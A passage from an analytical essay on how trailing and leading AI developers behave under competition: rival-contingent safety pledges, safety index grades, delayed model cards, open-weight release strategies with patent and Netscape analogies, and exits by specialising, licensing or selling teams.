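| The opponent's last choice was Unsafe | 0.640 (p = 0.001) | 0.607 (p = 0.002) |

The coefficient of −0.296 means that each extra step ahead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26%, so players who were behind took more risks. But this only weakly supports the paper's title. The result is only just statistically significant, and it loses significance if the analysis leaves out the player's first-round choice. It also applies only after a round in which both players chose Safe. After both chose Unsafe, the estimates in the same regression add up to about +0.2, so players who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose Unsafe again.

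The opponent's last move was a stronger predictor. An Unsafe choice by the opponent raised the odds of an Unsafe reply by more than 80%. Even this effect was less clear in the type of analysis the researchers had preregistered, where the effects of the opponent's move (p = 0.057) and of position (p = 0.064) both narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold.

The rules may also have produced some of the effect of position. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose could choose Unsafe and collect its higher payments at little risk. A trailing AI developer lacks this protection, because an accident can ruin even a company in fifth place.

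Most importantly, the setback hurt only the player who took the risk. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether people who are behind become more willing to endanger others. Some players might have been more careful if their choices could have harmed a stranger.

### Safety promises that depend on rivals

If the experiment is a guide, the more likely danger is that developers will copy the risks their rivals take. Some have already said that their safeguards may depend on what other developers do.

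Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic was to pause if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The commitment didn't depend on other developers doing the same.

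Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The company still promised to delay development and deployment as needed, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", as quoted by Axios. This clause would never require a developer that is behind to delay, since it has no lead, and would require little of one that is nearly tied with a rival. The clause resembles the result of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks.

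The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists safety measures that the company thinks the whole industry should adopt, but Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In a separate set of "competitor-contingent commitments", it promises to follow them when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so too. Its reason is that if a careful developer stopped alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen.

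That reasoning is similar to Polborn's, and it is sound if a pause would only let a less careful company take over. But the developer decides for itself whether this is the case, at a time when it has a strong commercial reason to keep going. Two developers with the same policy could each cite the other as a reason to continue.

In one respect, the change was smaller than it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay whose author accepts significant responsibility for the rewrite, points out that earlier versions of the policy also let Anthropic revise its main commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, but it had given up a promise that outsiders could have held it to.

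OpenAI had already adopted a similar clause in April 2025, when it updated its Preparedness Framework. The clause allows OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions make it harder to use a rival's behavior as an excuse, though OpenAI would again decide whether they had been met.

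Expert reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) concluded that Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened earlier commitments to pause. Three of the four companies were at or near the frontier when they weakened their commitments, so companies evidently do this even when they haven't fallen behind.

### What the safety grades show

The Future of Life Institute publishes the index twice a year. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, and it helped fund Han's work on the experiment. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence available up to June 3. The indicators covered testing, safety policies, governance, openness, current harms and plans for controlling very powerful AI. Scores run from 0 to 4.3.

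| Developer | Grade, December 2025 | Grade, July 2026 | Score, July 2026 | Published safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | yes |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 | no |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 | no |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | yes |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | no |
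| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 | no |

The companies with the best models received the best grades, in the same order. This fits the claim that trailing developers do less for safety, but the best score is eight times the worst, which conflicts with Polborn's prediction that everyone will choose the same restrictions.

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed safety framework, while xAI fell. Meta published the framework while spending heavily to catch up, so developers that are behind don't always cut back on safety. The experts still criticized Meta for not disclosing its danger thresholds and for giving its board no power over decisions to release models.

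xAI fell from fourth place to seventh. It has published a safety framework, but no procedure connects its danger thresholds to decisions about releasing a model. Reviewers found no data on whether its models could speed up AI research, which matters for judging whether people could lose control of AI development. They also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

Part of xAI's fall may come from changes in the index. The Future of Life Institute added two indicators, on serious safety incidents and military use, to its current harms category, one of three in which xAI received an F. Reviewers criticized xAI in that category over reports that people had used Grok to create sexual images of children. These harms are real, but they are weak evidence that xAI had become less careful since December. xAI also did not return the institute's survey, for the first time since the index's first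 edition, so reviewers had less information about it.

The grades reward openness as well as safety, because outsiders can't see most of what a company does. The institute acknowledges, for example, that it can't assess how much a company spends on protecting its weights. The reviewers also aren't neutral about AI risk. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that several have long shared the institute's concerns. One of the seven, Robert Trager, co-wrote two of the race models described above.

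Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes open-weight developers, whose customers can add their own safety controls. That may explain part of Mistral's low score, but not its lack of a published safety framework. Customers could also remove safeguards from an open-weight model, so its developer has more reason to test for dangerous abilities before release.

### Late and missing safety reports

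Developers usually describe their safety tests in a document called a system card or model card. It is easier to verify that this document was late than that a test was careless, because both the model and the document have release dates.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card in August. Each model put its developer at the top of at least one major ranking, so both companies were competing for the lead when they delayed the model cards. The models of close races would predict such delays, although the companies may have finished the tests on time and only been slow to write them up.

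DeepSeek, which was further behind, released R1 without a detailed safety evaluation and published one only eight months later, with the *Nature* paper. Anyone could download and modify R1 in the meantime, so the delay mattered more than it would have for a closed model, which DeepSeek could have withdrawn.

A leading developer can leave out a safety report too. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card because, it said, the model was not a frontier model. The company also told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing had ended only "after some period of broad internal use". A model that can act on its own could do harm inside the company during that period. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside testing related to internal use, so others may well do the same or worse.

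The largest difference is between companies that publish some account of their tests for dangerous capabilities and those that publish very little. In the index's risk assessment category, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a C+, while Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral received an F. But none of the nine companies had run trials to measure how much its current flagship model would help a person do something dangerous, such as make a biological weapon.

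### Rank, culture or resources

Trailing developers clearly disclose less about safety on average, but being behind may not be the cause. They also tend to have less money, and several of those that disclose the least operate outside the United States, under different laws.

Resources explain only part of the pattern. Large trials with human participants and strong protection against theft are expensive, so a small developer may have to do without them. But a safety framework costs very little compared with training a model, and Alibaba could easily afford one. xAI had the money to build one of the world's largest AI data centers and still received an F, and Meta, which planned to spend well over $100 billion in 2026, received only a D+. In theoretical work, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that extra resources can raise or lower the chance that AGI causes a disaster, depending on the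 level of competition.

Company culture explains some cases that rank and money can't. Z.ai and DeepSeek had the same capability score in October 2026, yet Z.ai's safety score was almost twice as high. Z.ai answered the institute's survey and DeepSeek didn't, which may account for some of the difference. At Meta, reviewers noticed a change in attitude toward the risks of advanced AI after the company replaced the leaders of its AI work. Leaders' public statements are a poor guide to culture, though. Elon Musk has warned about AI for years, but reviewers said xAI's conduct didn't match his warnings.

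Laws also affect the grades. Four Western developers and xAI published or updated their frameworks as deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union. The institute attributes the ratings of the Chinese companies without frameworks largely to Chinese regulation rather than to the companies' own choices. A developer that publishes a framework because a law requires it may look more careful without having changed its priorities.

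Following the same company over time helps separate the effect of rank from the other explanations. If falling behind causes corner-cutting, a developer's grade should drop when it loses ground and recover when it catches up. Meta and xAI fit this pattern. Meta's grade rose after Muse Spark brought it closer to the frontier, and xAI's fell in the year after Grok 4 lost its place there. But OpenAI's grade also fell, although the company stayed at the frontier. DeepSeek's and Z.ai's fell too, even though the best open-weight models had been getting closer to the leaders since 2024.

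Culture therefore seems to explain more of the differences between companies than rank does, but competition better explains why leaders withdrew promises. Grok 4.6 brought xAI close to the leaders in August, two months after the institute stopped collecting evidence. If xAI's safety practices remain as weak as they were when it was further behind, its position in the race was probably not their main cause.

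## Releasing model weights

A trailing developer can also give its model away by releasing the weights. It then permanently loses control of something that may have cost billions of dollars to build. But that money is already spent, so the decision depends on how much more the developer could earn by keeping the model to itself, which is often not much. Zhang and colleagues' figures on how quickly frontier models lose sales suggest that a second-best model soon has little commercial value.

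### Why a company might give a model away

One reason to release weights is to limit what the leader can charge, which is strategic disclosure in the strict sense. Suppose a job is worth $10 to a customer if the leader's model does it and $7 if a free model does it, and the free model costs $1 to run. The customer gains $6 by using the free model, so the leader can charge at most $4. If the free model's work improves to be worth $9, the leader can charge at most $2. But if the free model can't do the job at all, the leader doesn't have to change its price.

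A developer far behind the frontier therefore does little damage to the leader by releasing its weights. It also bears the whole cost of the release, while all the leader's other rivals share the benefit. In summer 2026 Moonshot charged $15 for a million tokens (pieces of words) of output from its open-weight Kimi K3. According to *Meta Sparks A Price War*, the same amount of output cost $25 from Claude Opus 4.8, $30 from GPT-5.6 Sol and $50 from Claude Fable 5. The comparison is rough because models use different numbers of tokens for the same task, but free weights evidently hadn't forced the leaders to match Moonshot's price.

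While promoting Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that Meta sold cheaply, Mark Zuckerberg complained that other companies' prices had "very high margins". A company with advertising income can put pressure on a rival's margins by cutting its own prices and, unlike a release of weights, a price cut can be reversed later.

A second motive is to sell more of a complement, meaning a product that people use together with models and buy more of when models get cheaper. The chipmaker Nvidia is the clearest case, because every open-weight model needs chips to run on. According to Tunguz, Nvidia has committed $26 billion to developing open models as a defense against its own cloud customers. If a few closed developers controlled all the good models, they and their cloud partners would have more power over which chips to buy.

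The argument is weaker for Meta. Zuckerberg said in 2024 that releasing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue" as it would for a company that sells access to its models, according to Fortune (2025). That explains why the release cost Meta little, but not why Meta chose it, since Meta could have used Llama to improve its apps without releasing it. Releasing Llama helps Meta's main business only if outsiders' work makes the models better or cheaper for Meta too.

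Freely released weights can also attract programmers, who write tools for a model and then build products around it. The program llama.cpp, one of the most widely used for running models on a personal computer, is named after Meta's Llama model. It now runs many competitors' models too, so the standard Meta started also benefits its competitors.

Finally, a developer may release weights out of conviction or to support national policy. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that he saw open source as more cultural than commercial, and that keeping a technology closed gives only temporary protection. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American developers to release open models, partly so that those models would become standards abroad. Chinese policy also supports open models.

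### Publishing to spoil a patent

Legal scholars had analyzed a similar tactic in patent races. In *Publish or Perish*, Parchomovsky (2000) argued that a firm about to lose such a race may do better to publish its research. To qualify for a patent, an invention must be new and not obvious from what is already public. If one firm has designed a chip 10% faster than any on the market, a rival can publish a design that is only 5% faster. The first firm's chip may then seem too small an advance to deserve a patent, which would leave the rival free to use the technology.

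Parchomovsky illustrates this with a dice game. Two drug firms each pay $1 to roll a die that is equally likely to show 1 or 4, and each can pay another $1 to roll again. A firm's rolls are added to give its steps of progress. A patent requires at least six steps beyond public knowledge, so only a firm that rolls two 4s can get one. The patent is worth $20 to its owner, and the other firm gets nothing. But if the other firm has reached 5 and publishes, the leader's 8 is only three steps beyond public knowledge. Neither firm gets a patent, and each earns $8.

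Suppose one firm has rolled a 1 and its rival a 4. The trailing firm can't win, because its best possible total is 5, so it would quit if it couldn't publish. If it can, a second roll gives it a one-in-four chance of reaching 5 while its rival reaches 8, and publishing to block the patent would then earn it $8. The second roll is worth $2 on average and costs $1, so the firm keeps doing research only to block its rival's patent.

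The leader would do better to pay the laggard not to publish, since the two firms earn $20 between them with a patent and $16 without one. Any payment between $8 and $12 would leave both better off. Parchomovsky expected few such deals, because paying one rival would attract threats from others, many of them empty. Lichtman, Baker and Kraus (2000), in *Strategic Disclosure in the Patent System*, disagreed, pointing out that a laggard can prove its threat is real by showing the leader the finished article.

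Lichtman and colleagues also found that publishing benefits a laggard only if it has little chance of overtaking the leader, because it might otherwise have won the patent it blocks. With the dice game's payoffs, and ignoring research costs, a firm should publish only if its chance of winning the $20 patent is below 40%. They thought laggards rarely had such opportunities under the American law of the time, which favored the first inventor and gave that inventor a year to file after a rival's publication. A rival's failed attempts could also count as evidence that the invention wasn't obvious.

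They were more optimistic about disclosure by leaders. A leader may persuade its rivals to give up by showing how far ahead it is, or by reducing the value of the patent everyone wants. Disclosure may also keep rivals busy imitating, as in Lee's disk-drive study.

The America Invents Act of 2011 changed the law so that, for applications from March 2013, the patent goes to the first inventor to file. A laggard therefore has longer to publish, because its article can block a rival's patent if it appears any time before the rival applies. *Strategic Scientific Disclosure* (Valentine, Zhang and Zheng, 2024) used the change to study how listed American companies behaved between 2008 and 2015. For each technology, it ranked the companies working in it by the share of their own patents in that technology, and counted the bottom quarter as laggards. IBM was a laggard in aircraft, which accounted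 for 0.004% of its patents, compared with 9.4% of Boeing's.

After the change, companies filed fewer patents in the areas where they lagged and were more likely to abandon those areas. They also published more scientific papers there than in areas where they weren't behind. The increase was larger among companies short of money and in more competitive technologies. The patent office then rejected more of their competitors' applications for being obvious or not new.

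We would expect these results if Parchomovsky's argument is right, but the measure of lagging is crude. IBM's tiny share of aircraft patents mostly shows that it specializes in other things, not that it lost a race for a particular invention. A company leaving a field may also publish its remaining research because it no longer has a reason to keep it secret. The increase in rejections is the best evidence that the publications hurt competitors, whether or not the companies intended that.

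### Where the analogy with patents fails

Releasing model weights doesn't block anyone's patent, so the leader can keep selling its own model and loses only the customers who find the free one good enough. In the dice game, a firm with a score of 5 can cancel the whole advantage of a firm with 8, but releasing an AI model that far behind would not cost the leader its best customers.

Because weights are a working product, an AI developer has to train a competitive model before it has anything worth releasing, whereas a firm can block a rival's drug patent with an article about research it never finished. The AI developer's other rivals can also use the model once it is released. The reward is more direct than for publishing research, in that people can use the model the same day and the developer gets the credit.

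Lichtman and colleagues' condition may still apply. A developer has something to lose by giving away its best work if it expects to take the lead, but not if it has little hope of leading. If the condition does apply, whether a trailing developer releases its weights should depend on its plans as well as its rank.

### Netscape's source code

Software offers a closer precedent. Netscape released its Navigator web browser in December 1994 and soon had most of the market. Microsoft launched Internet Explorer the following August, gave it away and later built it into Windows. By the end of 1997 Netscape was losing market share and money. On January 22, 1998, shortly after announcing layoffs, it made its browser free and said it would publish the next version's source code, the instructions that programmers write and edit.

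Microsoft already charged nothing for its browser, so Netscape couldn't reduce its rival's margin. But Netscape earned money from its server software and website, both complements to the browser. If Microsoft controlled how people reached the web, it could steer them away from both. Netscape also hoped outside programmers would help it keep up with a much larger company.

Netscape published the code on March 31, 1998, through a project called Mozilla, after removing parts that belonged to other companies. Jamie Zawinski, one of Mozilla's founders, resigned a year later and counted only about 30 part-time outsiders working alongside about 100 Netscape employees. The developers had meanwhile decided to rewrite much of the browser, which delayed the next major version, Netscape 6, until November 2000. Reviewers found it slow and unstable, and Internet Explorer's share of the browser market rose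 above 90%.

AOL agreed to buy Netscape in November 1998 for $4.2 billion in stock. In 2003 it ended most of its work on the browser and helped set up the nonprofit Mozilla Foundation to continue the project. The foundation released Firefox in November 2004, and around 2010 Firefox had close to a third of the market by some counts.

Releasing its browser code did not save Netscape, but six years later it gave the web a serious alternative to Internet Explorer. An AI developer can't wait that long for a return on a model that will be out of date within a year. The developer doesn't have to wait for outsiders to finish the model, but it may also get less help from them. Programmers who improved Mozilla's code could add their changes to the shared version, while a company that adapts an open-weight model often keeps the result to itself.

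### Meta opens, closes and reopens

Meta offered the first Llama model to researchers in February 2023, and the weights leaked soon afterward. That July, it released Llama 2 under a license that let most companies use it commercially. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Llama models gave Meta influence among developers, even as its rivals earned more by selling access. In July 2025, three months after Llama 4's poor reception, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly.

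In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model. Outside developers could use it only through a private preview for selected partners, which made it less accessible than the models its rivals sold (Fortune, 2026). Meta said it hoped to open later versions. *Life After Llama* reports that the decision worried developers who had built projects on Llama.

Meta changed course again on August 10, when it released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that can run on a laptop, under the Apache 2.0 license, which allows almost any use. It also promised to open the larger Muse Spark 1.2. In an essay published that day, Zuckerberg warned against letting a few companies or governments control advanced AI. *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (Chan, 2026) quotes his argument that if developers who serve institutions take the lead, "the balance of power will favor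 larger institutions over individuals".

On October 15 Meta released the promised model as Muse Spark Open. It has 816 billion parameters, of which it uses 42 billion at a time, and it can run on two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers. Meta said in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that it wanted "everyone to have access to the best models". But three days earlier it had launched its best model, Muse Wonder, which it wants to keep proprietary, according to Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026). Lambert concludes that Muse Spark Open is probably Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training. Meta had released a newer version of the closed Muse Spark in September, so it had at least two better models when it released the weights of this one.

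Muse Spark Open was easily the best American open-weight model at the time, but Lambert placed it behind two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, that were two or three months old. It may still attract more users than they do, since Lambert has repeatedly found that developers adopt Western open-weight models far more than Chinese ones of similar size and performance.

Meta was behind the leaders throughout these years, so its rank alone can't explain why it closed its models and then reopened some, and its plans explain more. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* suggests that Meta went proprietary to chase Anthropic and OpenAI, then returned to open models when the cost of running AI surged and businesses wanted more control over it. Throughout 2026, Meta kept private the models it hoped would take the lead and released the weights of ones that couldn't,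 as Lichtman and colleagues would expect of a developer that is behind but has a real chance of winning.

Zuckerberg's convictions may be sincere, but they were not strong enough to make Meta release Muse Wonder's weights. Nolan suggests that Meta also wanted to regain momentum and reassure investors that it was still competitive. A release that makes Meta the top American developer of open-weight models serves both purposes, even if several Chinese models are better.

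### Chinese developers

Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed, and so few people used it that the company decided to release the weights of later ones, according to the blog Interconnected. Hardly anyone in the United States had heard of Moonshot until programmers discovered that its open models were good and cheap. Kimi K3 eventually reached the front page of *The New York Times*.

Moonshot also lacks the computing power to serve everyone who wants its models. It had to pause new sign-ups after launching Kimi K3 on its own platform on July 16, 2026. It released the weights on July 27, which let cloud companies with spare chips take on some of the demand. Open weights also suit customers who won't send sensitive data to a Chinese company but will run a Chinese model on their own machines. Moonshot followed the same order with Kimi K3.1 Pro, giving testers access in October and publishing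 the weights in November.

DeepSeek has always released its main models openly, starting in 2023, so its example doesn't show that falling behind makes a developer release its weights. It put R1 under the MIT license, which places almost no limits on commercial use. The hedge fund behind DeepSeek paid for its early research, so the company could afford to act on Liang's convictions. Z.ai has also released its flagship models, though it has attached conditions to the latest one.

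Alibaba has been more selective. In July 2025 it released its new Qwen models under Apache 2.0, according to Willison (2026). But it has tried offering the most advanced version of Qwen only on its own cloud, and the developer site BestHub lists Qwen 3.6-Plus as closed. The complement argument can support either policy, because free models increase demand for cloud computing in general and an exclusive model brings customers to Alibaba's cloud. A company that rents out computers has a reason to open its models only if it captures enough of the new demand.

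### Mistral, Reflection and Amazon

Mistral's history fits the idea that developers withhold their weights when they get near the frontier. The French company became known in 2023 for small open-weight models. In February 2024 it launched Mistral Large as a closed model and ranked it second only to GPT-4 among models that anyone could buy access to. It then fell further behind the frontier, and in December 2025 it released the weights of Mistral Large 3. It announced Mistral Large 4 in October 2026, and The Next Web reported that it released the weights later that month. By then its gap to the frontier had widened, and a European company could still attract customers who wanted to avoid both American and Chinese suppliers.

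Reflection, an American company founded in 2024, switched from coding agents to open models in 2025. Lambert counts its first model, Beam, alongside Muse Spark Open as part of an American recovery. Before those two, developers could choose from more than 20 Chinese open-weight models that were better than the best Western one. Reflection and Mistral both announced test scores before their weights were ready, and Meta released a better model before either company released its weights. With so many suppliers of open models, releasing weights no longer sets a trailing developer apart.

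Amazon's Ergo, released in December, is harder to explain as an attack on the leaders. Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and sells access to Claude, so it would lose money if Anthropic's margins fell. It also owns the largest cloud business, and its earlier Nova models were available only there. An open model gives customers another reason to rent Amazon's computers, especially if they want an American alternative to Kimi. The complement motive therefore seems most likely, although customers can also run Ergo on other companies' machines.

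### OpenAI's open models

Leading developers sometimes release model weights too. OpenAI was a leader when it released two models called gpt-oss on August 5, 2025, also under Apache 2.0. They were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI said the larger one performed about as well as o4-mini, which it had launched in April and was still selling.

But OpenAI launched GPT-5 two days later and kept it closed, so the model it gave away was much weaker than its best. OpenAI was also behind in open-weight models. A few days earlier, Willison had written that the best ones now came from Chinese developers, and wondered whether OpenAI had delayed its own to beat them. Sam Altman had said in January, shortly after DeepSeek released R1, that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open models.

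Lichtman and colleagues' argument about leaders could also apply. A free model that is good enough for many jobs reduces what trailing developers can earn, and it costs little to a company whose customers mostly pay for a better one. If OpenAI hoped to discourage its Chinese rivals, it failed, because they kept releasing stronger models. Google follows a similar policy with Gemma, a family of small open-weight models developed alongside the closed Gemini.

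| Developer | Position at the time | Weights released | Its best model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | trailing | R1 (January 2025) | yes |
| OpenAI | leading | gpt-oss (August 2025) | no |
| xAI | just behind | Grok 2 (August 2025) | no |
| Z.ai | trailing | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | yes |
| Meta | trailing | Muse Spark Open (October 2026) | no |
| Mistral | trailing | Large 4 (October 2026) | yes |
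| Moonshot | trailing | Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | yes |

The prediction that trailing developers release their weights and leaders don't is therefore about half right. Every developer in the table that released its best model was trailing, but trailing developers with other ways to reach customers, such as Meta and xAI, often kept their best models closed and released older ones. Moonshot and Mistral are the best evidence that a developer's position affects its release policy, because each changed its policy as its prospects changed. But Moonshot opened its models because few people were using them, a commercial problem that a technical leader could also have.

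### Free up to a point

A growing number of licenses put conditions on large companies. Llama 2's license was an early example, and required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to get a separate license. Later licenses set much lower limits, often based on revenue.

| Model | Who the condition applies to | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue | display the model's name |
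| Devstral 2, from Mistral (December 2025) | companies with over $20 million in monthly revenue | not use the model under this license |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | companies that sell access to models and have over $20 million in yearly revenue | sign an agreement with Moonshot |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | companies that sell access to models and have over $10 billion in yearly revenue | pass a security review by Z.ai |
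| Muse Spark Open (October 2026) | companies with over $20 million in monthly revenue that deploy the model | get a separate license from Meta |

Moonshot asked large companies for publicity when it released Kimi K2 and for a contract when it released Kimi K3 a year later. Almost every cloud company that resells models earns more than $20 million a year, so Interconnected expects Moonshot to get a share of their income. Companies can still run Kimi K3 for their own purposes without paying.

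Such terms make releasing weights less effective at driving down prices. If anyone could host a model without permission, competition should push its price toward the cost of running it. On the day Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights, seven companies offered the model through OpenRouter, and Willison found that most charged the same as Moonshot. One day's prices don't prove that the license was responsible, but a host that has to share its revenue has less room to undercut the developer. Moonshot is using open weights partly to earn money when other companies host its model.

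Developers tend to put stricter terms on their strongest models. Z.ai released the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash under the MIT license two days before the flagship. Meta chose Apache 2.0 for Muse Glimmer but wrote its own license for the larger Muse Spark Open. Besides the revenue limit, that license requires companies that use the model in their products to display "Built with Muse" and follow Meta's acceptable use rules.

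Lambert points out that these terms also cover the model's outputs, so it is unclear whether another developer can safely train on those outputs. In his August essay, Zuckerberg had defended distillation on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe", but Meta's license makes it legally risky to distill Muse Spark Open.

The conditions may matter less in practice than on paper. Lambert says almost no one has obeyed similar requirements to display a model's name, and expects Meta to pursue only the worst violations. No court has tested the license. Large companies, which the revenue limits are aimed at, are the most likely to comply because they have the most to lose in a lawsuit.

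For a Chinese developer, charging hosts also creates a political risk. An American company that downloads Moonshot's model weights may not legally be doing business with Moonshot, but one that signs a revenue agreement clearly is. Interconnected argues that this would make it easier for the US government to block the arrangement.

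## Moving to a niche, selling or merging

A developer that releases its weights still has to pay for its next training run. If it can't, it may have to stop competing at the frontier and find another use for its staff, chips and models. Chipmakers have faced this problem for decades, because each new generation of chips tends to cost more to develop than the last.

### How GlobalFoundries left the leading edge

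GlobalFoundries makes chips that other companies design. On August 27, 2018, it indefinitely suspended work on its 7-nanometer process, then the newest generation of manufacturing technology. It had expected to start making its customers' first 7-nanometer chips within months. *GlobalFoundries Stops All 7nm Development* (Shilov and Cutress, 2018) reports that Gary Patton, the company's chief technology officer, said the reasons were financial, not technical.

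The main problem was scale. Suppose a new process costs $3 billion to develop and stays at the leading edge for three years. GlobalFoundries had one advanced factory, which could process 60,000 wafers (the silicon discs cut into chips) a month, or about 2.2 million over three years. Development would add about $1,400 to the cost of each wafer. For a rival with three times the capacity, it would add less than $500.

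Customers would also have expected 5-nanometer and 3-nanometer chips to follow. A larger factory and another generation or two would have cost $10–15 billion more. Mubadala, the Abu Dhabi investment fund that owned GlobalFoundries, had already spent over $20 billion in ten years. Sales had grown by half between 2013 and 2017, but the company still wasn't profitable, and Mubadala didn't want to keep paying.

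GlobalFoundries (2018) moved many of its best engineers to its older 12- and 14-nanometer processes to add features such as radio circuits and built-in memory. It cut about 5% of its staff and stopped its early research on 5 and 3 nanometers. It also turned its custom-chip design business into a separate subsidiary that could have GlobalFoundries' competitors make its most advanced chips.

The decision left Intel, Samsung and the Taiwanese company TSMC at the leading edge, according to IEEE Spectrum's *GlobalFoundries Halts 7-Nanometer Chip Development*. Intel mostly manufactured its own designs, so a company that needed a manufacturer for a 7-nanometer chip could choose only between Samsung and TSMC. GlobalFoundries' largest customer, AMD, switched its future processors to TSMC (McLellan, 2018, *And Then There Were Three*), and IBM later chose Samsung.

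The remaining companies did not slow down. TSMC began mass production at 5 nanometers in 2020 and at 3 nanometers in late 2022. GlobalFoundries had never been first to market with a new generation, so its rivals had not been racing mainly against it.

### Four kinds of exit

A developer pays to train a frontier model once, however many customers it has, just as a chipmaker pays once to develop a manufacturing process. A developer with fewer customers therefore has to recover more of the cost from each one. If it can't, it has four ways to leave the race, or at least to stop competing alone.

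| Exit | Staff | Compute | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specializing | some leave, and the rest work on a narrower product | the company needs less for training | small or specialized ones, or other companies' |
| Licensing a rival's model | most stay and adapt the rival's technology | the company still needs chips to serve its users | depend on the rival's |
| Selling the team or company | key people move to the buyer | the buyer supplies it | the buyer gets a license or full ownership |
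| Merging with a richer firm | stay with the merged company, at least at first | the two companies share it | development usually continues |

Only some companies that move to a niche, sell or merge are giving up on building frontier models. A company may merge with a richer one because it wants to keep building them.

### AI21 stops selling models

Amnon Shashua, Yoav Shoham and Ori Goshen founded the Israeli company AI21 Labs in 2017. Its Jurassic model was a serious competitor to GPT-3 in 2021. But keeping up would have cost billions of dollars a year, while its revenue was apparently only in the tens of millions, according to Globes' *After raising $700m, AI21 Labs looks for exit*.

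On May 18, 2026, AI21 announced that it would stop selling its models, which it called "not a sufficient source of income on their own". It laid off 110 of its 180 employees, according to Globes' *Shashua's AI21 Labs laying off 60% of employees*. Most of those who stayed were researchers and product developers working on Maestro, a system for managing AI agents. For a given task, Maestro predicts how much different combinations of models and tools would cost and how likely they are to succeed, then runs simulations to find the best one.

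AI21 is still improving its own language models for use in Maestro. Maestro can also coordinate models from other companies, so a better model from OpenAI, which used to make Jurassic harder to sell, can now make Maestro more useful.

AI21 had first tried to sell itself, but talks with the cloud company Nebius failed, and Nebius instead signed a contract to use AI21's Maestro, according to Calcalist's *AI21 cuts more than 60% of its workforce in major strategic overhaul*. AI21 said its Maestro contracts were worth tens of millions of dollars. That amount could support a company of 70 people but would pay for very little frontier training.

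The new business is not yet secure. Shashua left in July, and in *עברנו חמישה שלבי אבל בשעה*, Gilad (2026) counts four changes in the company's business focus. A company that stops competing at the frontier still has to find a product people want, and it may have fewer staff and less money to do so.

The Chinese company 01.AI stopped pre-training large models in March 2025 and now adapts DeepSeek's models for business customers, according to the blog post *Two Ways to Die, One Way to Live* (2026).

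### Apple pays for Gemini

Apple had plenty of money to build a frontier model, but it earns most of its income from devices and the services that run on them, so it needed a good model in the iPhone more than it needed to own the best one. In January 2026, Apple and Google (2026) announced a multi-year agreement to base the next generation of Apple's models on Gemini. Apple planned to pay about $1 billion a year, according to Bloomberg's *Apple, Google Confirm Multiyear Deal for AI Technology, Siri* (2026). Meta expected to spend well over 100 times as much on capital projects in 2026, though not all of that was for AI models.

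In June, Apple executives described a family of five models, according to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026). Apple trained four of them on its own data and refined them with outputs from Gemini, rather than simply putting Google's chatbot on its phones. This is distillation with Google's permission, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic accuse Chinese developers of distilling their models without permission.

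The fifth and most capable model runs on Nvidia chips in Google's cloud. Apple's head of AI, Amar Subramanya, said it was similar in quality to Google's frontier models. Apple therefore depends on Google for technology and some computing power. It has kept its own AI researchers, so it could try to build a frontier model without Google later. If the agreement ended, Apple's small models would still work but would soon be out of date.

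A trailing developer might also license a rival's model while it finishes its own. In March 2026 Meta's leaders discussed using Gemini in some products because Meta's next model was late, according to the blog Cross Entropy (2026). Meta released Muse Spark the following month.

### Buying a team without buying the company

In 2024, three AI start-ups lost their leaders to much larger companies. Each larger company hired key staff and paid to license the start-up's technology, but the start-up continued to exist.

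| Start-up | Larger company | Who moved | What the start-up did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection (March) | Microsoft | Mustafa Suleyman and the core team | sold AI services to businesses |
| Adept (June) | Amazon | the founders and about 80% of the team | worked on software agents |
| Character.AI (August) | Google | Noam Shazeer and some of the researchers | kept its chatbot app and made more use of other companies' models |

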